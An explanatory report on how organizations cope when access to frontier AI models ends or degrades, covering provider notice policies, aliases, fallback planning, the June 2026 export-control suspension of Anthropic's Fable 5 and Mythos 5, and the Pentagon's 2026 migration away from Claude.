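# How organizations would cope if access to frontier AI models were suddenly withdrawn or degraded

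## The ways access to a model can end or change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that the label marks a rank and not a separate kind of technology. A model therefore stops being a frontier model as stronger ones appear. Organizations use these models to write software, answer customers, search documents and draft reports.

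Most frontier models run only on computers that their developer or a cloud company controls. An organization that uses one sends it requests over the internet and never holds a copy. The developer can change the model or switch it off, the cloud company can stop selling it, and a government can order either to do so. How much an organization suffers depends on what it has lost, how much warning it had and what alternatives it has.

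### Five routes to a model

The simplest way for employees to use a model is through a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the provider decides which model answers. Afridi and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, which makes the model hard to distinguish from the product around it. OpenAI could change the answers customers get by adjusting only the router. Some organizations also build customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, for their staff. OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 allow the company to remove any GPT at any time, for any reason, without notice.

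An organization that wants a model inside its own software uses the API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the provider's computers. The customer names the model it wants, but the provider can still retire that model, suspend the account or change the interface. For example, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the API version of October 21, 2026 dropped three settings that control how varied a model's answers are, and a request that includes any of them now returns an error.

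Cloud platforms such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure resell other developers' models. Either the reseller or the developer can end a customer's access, and they set retirement dates separately. Microsoft lists October 14, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 on Azure, while OpenAI keeps the model on its own API until January 14, 2027.

Many organizations also use frontier models they did not choose, because a supplier has built the model into a help-desk tool, a database or an office program. The supplier decides when to replace the model. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis software, planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on May 1, 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Anthropic retired the model from its own API on June 15, more than six weeks later.

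The last route is to run an open-weight model in-house. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, or weights, and run it on computers of their choice. No provider can switch off a downloaded copy, though a government could forbid its use and the organization needs the hardware to run it. A copy on somebody else's computers gives less protection. Snowflake's list for May 1 also included two of OpenAI's open-weight models, so customers who used them through Snowflake had to move, while anyone with their own copy could keep using it. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "fully open and sovereign" for models whose training data and training steps are all public, so that others can rebuild them from scratch. Without that data and those steps, an organization can keep running and adapting the old model, but it depends on the developer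 for a successor.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, so software that uses one should get the same model every time. An alias is a name for whichever version the provider currently chooses, so the model behind it can change.

Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind each full model ID stays constant for as long as the ID exists, but it excludes aliases. In 2025 it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, and it advised customers to use fixed versions for live services. OpenAI has an alias, "chat-latest", that follows the model in ChatGPT. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved the alias again on November 24, 2026, and plans to keep doing so regularly. The same alias can also select different models on different platforms. According to Anthropic's documentation, "opus" in its coding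 tool selects Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's platform.

Specifying a model version gives customers less certainty at some other companies. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, on October 8. According to that day's change log, requests for 3.7 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Microsoft also upgrades many customers' deployments itself when a version retires, on a schedule it publishes in advance. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy, by contrast, requests to a retired model fail, and customers must migrate to another model themselves.

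A failed request stops the service, but somebody notices within minutes. Redirecting the request to another model keeps the service running, but the customer may never have tested that model. If it does the job worse, the result is silent degradation, in which quality falls but availability checks show no fault because the model still answers normally.

### What providers promise about notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may shorten any of these periods if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Every retirement it announced between December 2025 and November 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas users of Claude Opus 3 had about six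 months in 2025.

Actual notice can be shorter than the policy states. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI's page lists the dates without a reason. A developer on the OpenAI community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Google's log shows even shorter notice periods, including 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose end it announced in February 2026.

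Resellers add their own notice periods. AWS gives six months for most newly launched models and 45 days for the rest. Databricks, a data-analysis platform, gives 30 or 90 days, and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives 14. The developer's exceptions still apply when a customer goes through a reseller. For example, AWS applies OpenAI's notice terms to GPT-6.1 Sol, including the exception for safety and compliance.

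These promises cover the retirement of a model. The contract gives customers less protection against losing the whole service. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, half the minimum for retiring a single model, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. It may also suspend a customer if Anthropic's systems come under attack, if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off, if the customer breaks the rules, or if serving the customer would materially raise Anthropic's costs. Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension, but it accepts no liability for the resulting losses and does not warrant uninterrupted service.

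OpenAI's standard contract, the *Services Agreement*, has similar terms. The May 2025 version lets OpenAI suspend access without notice, as far as reasonably necessary, when the law requires it, when a customer breaks the rules or when there is a security emergency. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same right in a version dated January 2026. Either side may also terminate if the other becomes insolvent, which would free the customer from the contract but would not keep the model running.

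Under the standard terms, the firm notice periods apply to planned retirement, the event an organization could most easily prepare for. For sudden events, customers have little more than a promise of reasonable effort. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

### Eight scenarios compared

Access can end or worsen in at least eight ways. In a safety rollback, a provider removes or restricts a deployed model or capability because of a safety concern. A silent update is a change to a model, or to the system around it, that the provider does not announce to the customer. An emergency pause would be an order or agreement to stop running every model above some level of capability at short notice. A pause that covered only the training of new models would not affect existing access. The table gives typical cases, and its entries for provider failure and emergency pause are conjecture.

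| Scenario | Notice | Duration | Scope | Visible to the customer? | Substitutes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | None | Usually hours | One provider, or several that share a cloud | Yes, as errors and delays | Other providers; staff |
| Provider failure or shutdown | Days to months | Permanent, unless a buyer steps in | All of one provider's models | Yes | Other providers; perhaps copies at resellers for a time |
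| Cut-off of particular customers | None to 30 days | Until the dispute ends, or permanent | One customer or group, often across all of a provider's models | Yes | Other providers, unless they apply the same rule |
| Sanctions and export controls | None to months | Until the government relents | A country, a list of customers or particular models | Yes | Domestic models; downloaded open weights |
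| Safety rollback | Often none | Days to permanent | One model or one capability | Partly; it can look like a new refusal | Older models; other providers |
| Announced retirement | Two weeks to six months | Permanent | One model | Yes, for those who read the notices | The successor; other providers |
| Silent update | None | Until the next change | One model, alias or product | Hardly | A fixed snapshot, if one exists |
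| Emergency pause | Unknown, perhaps none | Unknown, perhaps months | Every model above a level | Yes | Models below the level; rule-based programs; staff |

Real events can combine several rows. In June 2026, for instance, a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, so a trade measure affected as many customers as a safety rollback would. Outages can also spread further than the customer expects. If two models from different developers run in the same data center, they are not independent backups, because one power fault can take down both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

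Several companies withdraw older models first from customers who are not using them. An organization that keeps an older model in reserve but never calls it may therefore lose access before it needs the model. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. On Databricks, once a retirement is announced, only customers who used the model in the preceding 30 days keep access. AWS may cut off a customer after 15 idle days once a model enters its notice period.

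### A support desk without its assistant

A fallback is whatever keeps a service going when its usual model is lost, whether another model, a rule-based program or people. Graceful degradation means continuing a service at lower speed, volume or quality instead of stopping it. Substitutability is how easily and quickly a lost model can be replaced in a given use.

An invented retailer illustrates graceful degradation. Its support desk receives 1,000 messages a day, of which an AI assistant answers 800 and five employees answer 200. If the assistant suddenly becomes unavailable and the retailer has prepared nothing, 800 customers a day get no reply. If the retailer has kept an old menu program that can answer 300 delivery questions a day, and has trained five people from other departments who can answer another 200 messages, the desk can still handle 700 messages a day. It handles refunds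 and safety complaints first, while customers with less urgent questions wait.

A fallback that is adequate for a short outage can be inadequate for a long suspension. Suppose a company loses the AI assistant that answers its messages and borrows one person from each of five other departments to help, but the backlog still grows by 300 messages a day. If the outage lasts a day, the assistant can clear the backlog when it returns. After 30 days, the backlog is 9,000 messages, and the five departments have each been short of a person for a month.

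At this desk, the model is easier to replace for some tasks than for others. A simple program can easily take over delivery questions, but complaints in a dozen languages need another capable model. Switching might take an hour if the retailer has already tested one on its own messages, or weeks if it has to rewrite its instructions and check the answers first. If no capable model is available, people who speak those languages will have to handle the complaints.

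### Why the evidence does not add up to one answer

No one has observed the loss of all frontier models at once. The existing evidence is about smaller losses, and each kind is misleading in a different way if treated as equivalent to a total loss.

Outages are a realistic test of sudden withdrawal because they happen without warning, but they are short. Workers can put off a task until the afternoon, so a few hours of downtime may do little harm even where a month would be ruinous. Outages can also make a long loss of access look worse than it would be, because a few hours is too short to hire, retrain or set up another model.

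Bans last longer, and economists use them as natural experiments, estimating cause and effect from an event they didn't control. But a ban covers only one product or one country, and some people get around it or switch to a competitor, so these studies measure the effect of restricted access rather than a complete loss.

In a controlled experiment, researchers can make sure that the tool is really gone, but only for a limited group of people working for a short time on tasks that somebody else chose. Such an experiment can show how a programmer performs without an assistant, but not what happens to a company whose suppliers, customers and regulators have all lost theirs in the same week.

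Whether a withdrawal affects one provider or all of them matters most for substitutes. When one provider fails, its customers can move to another, and the evidence from such failures reflects that option. If a pause covered every model above a certain level, all the affected organizations would turn at once to the same smaller models, rented hardware and temporary staff. A fallback that worked for one organization alone might not have enough capacity for all of them.

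## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models for every customer less than five hours after receiving a US government order. Both models came back within three weeks. The case has a precise timeline and some usage data, so it shows more about sudden withdrawal than contracts and notice policies can.

### From release to shutdown in three days

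Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use Anthropic's models to defend critical systems.

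GitHub (2026) began offering Fable 5 the same day in its coding assistant, Copilot, alongside older Claude models. It left the model off by default for business customers, so a company's programmers could use it only after an administrator turned it on.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed online, and the company received a formal order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

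The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times published its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

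The order still allowed Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including the recent Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The model stopped answering shortly before 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and the API returned an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. Willison had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 p.m., so customers who were watching the news on a Friday night had about an hour's warning. The API did not redirect requests to the older model,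 so software set to use Fable 5 failed unless it had a fallback or somebody changed the setting.

### A return in stages

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that there were more than 100, all American. Anthropic described them as organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", DW reported. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the Mythos 5 list at any time, so the approved organizations could lose access again.

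The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. DW reported that in a letter seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a stricter filter. Customers who used Anthropic's own products got it back first. Anthropic promised those who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft access only "as quickly as possible". An organization's wait therefore depended on its supplier as well as on the government.

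### Two accounts of why it happened

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, and officials explained it mostly through anonymous comments to reporters. One told Axios that Mythos was a national security threat and that other companies' models were not, because none was as capable. Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough and lost the government's trust. According to IAPP, another official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source for a further reason, the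 suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its conduct. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the finding was minor and that other public models could produce the same results. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. People close to the company told reporters that it had notified the government several times before the release, had received no details of the threat in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

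Anthropic later tested the reported results on eight other models and wrote that all eight could match the most advanced result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. This supports Anthropic on the technical point but does not settle how the company behaved on the phone, because the only witnesses are the two sides.

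Customers lost the model either because their supplier handled a complaint badly, by the officials' account, or because of a minor flaw of a kind that every model has, by Anthropic's. In either case, a customer could not have predicted the order from its own use of the model or done anything to prevent it.

### What customers used instead

Most Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8 through the same account and API. GitHub told Copilot users that Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models were unaffected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other rival models were also available.

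The best public data on switching models come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway routes requests from software to models from many developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that within four days of Fable 5's release, customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Vercel did not publish where those requests went after the shutdown.

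Its monthly totals give only hints. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Some customers may have moved demanding work to OpenAI because of the order. But Fable 5 did not exist in May, so its absence alone cannot explain a fall from May's level. Anthropic's share was also about the same in April as in June. Use of the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 grew quickly in late June, but the model became available on June 16, four days after the shutdown, and its use might have grown as fast without the shutdown.

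According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), daily use of Fable 5 returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had come back, but from different customers. The figures do not prove that early users left, because newcomers had all of July to try the model, whereas early users had had only a few days in June. If 100 teams had used it in June and all of them had returned, 900 new teams would have produced the same ratio.

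The gateway's customers can also switch models more easily than most companies. Vercel says changing models on its service is a one-line change. A company that connects directly to one developer, or has written long instructions for one model, would have more work to do.

Anthropic itself seems to have briefly lost some business. According to the press article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, the company's revenue growth weakened in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered.

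### Interrupted security work

Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, which is also why security teams wanted it. Earlier in June the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now runs an advisory firm, told Bloomberg Government that many companies with access were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test ways to defend their systems. Gloster thinks that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers make full use of frontier AI, and that the suspension shortened that time.

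On June 14, two days after the shutdown, more than a hundred security and technology executives, including staff of Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asking them to lift the ban. Nusca (2026) reported in *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* that by June 16 the letter had more than 125 signatories, among them the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos. The signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created market uncertainty, while Chinese developers were only months behind.

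The signatories also argued that older Claude models, GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint about lost capability, because defenders could have used those models for that work. The two arguments are consistent only if Mythos 5 was much better at other security tasks, as Anthropic says it was. Defenders would then have lost help mainly with their hardest work.

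Gloster and the executives described postponed testing, but they did not quantify the damage, for example by saying how many flaws went unfixed for two weeks, or say whether an attacker exploited any of them. No one reported that a security service had stopped. Many of the signatories also had a professional interest in getting the model back. Their letter is good evidence that specialists valued Mythos 5 highly, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the suspension caused.

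### Reactions from businesses and allied governments

For other businesses, the order changed what they expected of their suppliers more than it changed their work that month. In a note quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Deutsche Bank economist Jim Reid wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organization in Washington, told Axios that customers would now see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. Fortune's AI editor wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) that customers had recognized the need for fallbacks and that many more American companies were discussing open-weight models. But a company that discussed a second supplier in July may not have paid for one by December.

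Allies of the United States got no special access. The US government refused the United Kingdom's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At the G7 summit in France that week, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that his side would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

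That would take years. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5%, against 75% for the United States. In the meantime, the European Union sought guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defense, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Even governments that resented depending on the supplier were therefore asking it for a firmer commitment.

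### Foreign staff and embedded models

The order also created a legal problem that would have remained even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. Lawfare explains that under the US deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Releasing it to an Indian engineer in Seattle would therefore count in much the same way as releasing it to a customer in Mumbai.

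The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company immediately and needs no public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

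Lawyers disagree about whether the rules allow this, since users of a hosted model never hold a copy of it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick's letter targeted the models, and that the department's own export bureau has said potential access is not a "release" of technology. Tech Policy Press describes the question as open. But Anthropic complied while it negotiated, so its customers lost access regardless of who was right.

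Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to look beyond the people who log in to a model directly. Suppose an American software company has 50 engineers, eight of them foreign nationals, and has built Fable 5 into a tool that checks every change to its code. Blocking those eight engineers' accounts would not be enough, because the tool would still send their work to the model and return the answers to them. If the company has also built the model into a product it sells abroad, it would have to consider every foreign customer who uses that feature too. The company might not know it is using Fable 5 if its software automatically adopts the newest model or a supplier chose the model.

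Greenberg Traurig warned that moving to another model requires checks too. A company may have promised its customers to process their data in a certain way, or may have to validate a model before using it in a regulated business. Data retention did not complicate the move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept Fable 5 users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but on Copilot it did not retain Opus 4.8 users' data. A company moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would have had to accept looser privacy terms.

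Because Anthropic cut off everyone, companies did not have to sort their employees by nationality in June. The partial return on June 26 could have forced them to, but Lutnick's letter also covered the foreign employees of approved organizations. If a future order is narrower, or a provider becomes able to check nationality, only some members of a team might be able to use a model. Gloster warned that such restrictions would "fracture teams" and push people toward workarounds that are harder to see.

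### How far the case can be generalized

The suspension is strong evidence that customers can lose a model quickly. A widely sold model went from normal operation to complete shutdown in one evening after a government order. The government published no reasons, and users whom the order did not target also lost access. None of this depended on how customers used the model, so the same could happen to a model they had relied on for years.

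The suspension is much weaker evidence about how organizations cope when they lose a model they depend on, because hardly any could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Organizations had little time to rewrite their procedures around it, cut staff or forget how to work without it. Anthropic had also planned to include the model in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, so many subscribers were probably just trying it out.

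Later spending figures suggest that few businesses would have missed Fable 5 badly even in August. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that in the month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. Ramp attributes this to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's competing model. Fable 5 was more popular with Vercel's customers, growing to 13.2% of all spending on Vercel's gateway, or roughly a fifth of what went to Anthropic. In both sets of data, most of the money that businesses paid Anthropic went to models that the order had not affected.

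Customers also had good reason to expect the model back. While it was offline, bettors on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of a return before July 1 at about 70%, according to The Next Web. A company that expects to wait two weeks will postpone a difficult project or give it to Opus 4.8. One that expects to wait a year might sign a contract with another developer, hire people or drop the project. The June 2026 suspension offers almost no evidence about which of these longer-term options companies would choose or how well they would work.

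An order against Opus 4.8 would have been a harder test, because far more software used it and it was the fallback for Fable 5. Customers would have had the same few hours to move established work to another developer or to a weaker model.

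## Customers cut off by governments, sanctions or the provider

The June 2026 order took two models away from all of Anthropic's customers. In other cases, a single customer or group has lost a provider that everyone else could still use. Competing models remain available in these cases, so the outcome depends on how quickly the customer can switch and what it loses by switching. The largest example began on February 27, 2026, when President Donald Trump told US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

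### The order of February 27

The Pentagon used Claude for some of its most sensitive work. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the requirements for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26.

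Trump's order came the next day. Hegseth also barred the Pentagon's contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and allowed six months to move Anthropic's work to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by September 2.

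Pentagon staff could keep using Claude while they prepared to stop, which Fable 5's users could not do in June, because the government was ending its own access and Anthropic did not switch anything off.

### Civilian agencies that left within days

Civilian agencies also had six months, but several stopped almost at once. About 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's tools. A spokesman told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that they had moved "easily" to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were testing xAI's Grok (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* includes this and other agencies' responses).

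Thousands of State Department employees use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarize, draft and translate. The department moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024. A diplomat who asked it in March 2026 about a minister appointed in 2025 could have received an answer almost two years out of date, unless the chatbot had a recent document to work from. The service degraded gracefully, but the fix was temporary because GPT-4.1 was itself nearing retirement.

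A person who knew the system told FedScoop that the order had proved the department right to build StateChat on several models. NASA listed two chatbots that used Claude, one of them still planned, and FedScoop could not establish whether either could use another model. NASA said only that it would meet the six-month deadline.

The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude for summaries and drafts shortly after the announcement. It expected no effect on its work because it was still trying the tool out. The Department of Health and Human Services also shut off staff access immediately. It then told the technology chiefs of its divisions to find out which other systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, but not to change anything yet.

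Even agencies that switched quickly may not have known everywhere they were using Claude. FedScoop reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true number was almost certainly higher. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using it. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI, which reached Claude through AWS. An agency that recorded only the supplier's name would not have known that the order affected it.

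The reports of easy switching also come from the agencies' own spokespeople, who spoke days after a presidential order and had little incentive to complain. Such reports are plausible for coding assistants and chatbots, but no agency published figures on how much slower or worse its work became.

### Why a chatbot takes a day and an embedded system takes months

Replacing the model itself is quick, but reworking everything that people have built around it is slow. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple.

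Suppose an intelligence office has a program that processes 5,000 reports a night. It uses a model to pick out the names, places and dates in each one, then plots the results on a map. To replace the model, the office has to do the following, roughly in this order.

1. **Find every use.** The program may call the model in several places, and a supplier's component may call it in others.
2. **Reconnect the data.** The new model needs access to the same reports and search tools, and must respect the same limits on who may see what.
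3. **Rewrite the prompts.** The office has adjusted its instructions over months to suit one model. Another model may follow the same words differently.
4. **Validate the results.** The office runs old reports through both models and compares the output. If the new model misreads the date in 1% of reports, the map will contain 50 new errors every morning.
5. **Get security approval.** Reviewers have to clear the new model, and possibly the rebuilt program, before either touches classified material.
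6. **Retrain the staff.** Analysts have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong.

A chatbot needs much less of this. An employee reads the answer and can ask again if it looks odd, so he or she can adjust to most of the differences between models. In the map program, other software receives the answer and plots the date even if it is wrong. StateChat also ran on several models before the order, so the department could drop Claude without first connecting a replacement.

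Security approval can take the longest. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". In a Reuters story that Air Force Times carried in March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, put certification at 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor in the story said it could take months.

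It is easy to underestimate how much retraining users will need, because the new model may look much like the old one. Users learn a model's typical mistakes by trial and error. Lauren Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on machines), worries that for a while they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users, who have built the most elaborate workflows, are the most exposed.

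### The Pentagon's phase-out

Scientific American describes Claude's role at the Pentagon as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no ability to fire a weapon. But Maven, the Palantir platform the Pentagon used for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

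In the first weeks, some work became manual again. An official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were in some cases using Microsoft Excel instead. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built to sift through data. One contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

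Others delayed. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which would make leaving more work. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another developer or keep an easy way back to Claude. Those that depended on defense contracts were more cautious. Ten start-ups backed by J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work within days and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

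Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by September 10. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC story of October 5, carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was in several systems, according to a Korean summary of the same story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

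The whole migration therefore took about seven months, well under the 12 to 18 that Saunders estimated. But Saunders was describing certifying a new system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The department also treated the migration as urgent, and within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks. An organization with less influence over its suppliers and security reviewers might have needed the full 18 months.

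It is harder to say how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reason to describe the switch as a success, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven to the military. They may still be right, because models improved a great deal between February and September, and a competitor's later model could easily have been better than the version of Claude that users gave up.

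One official told Vincent that using Claude privately at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, which offered no API, no way to build agents and no connection to email. By this account, staff lost more from these missing features than they would from a slightly worse model.

Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. The Pentagon now uses several.

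### Where the court cases stood in late 2026

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company challenged the government in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the government's measures while the case went on, and on August 27 she ruled most of them unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it proper notice (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). She struck down the designation under a law on the defense industry and the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have required the Pentagon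 to keep using Claude.

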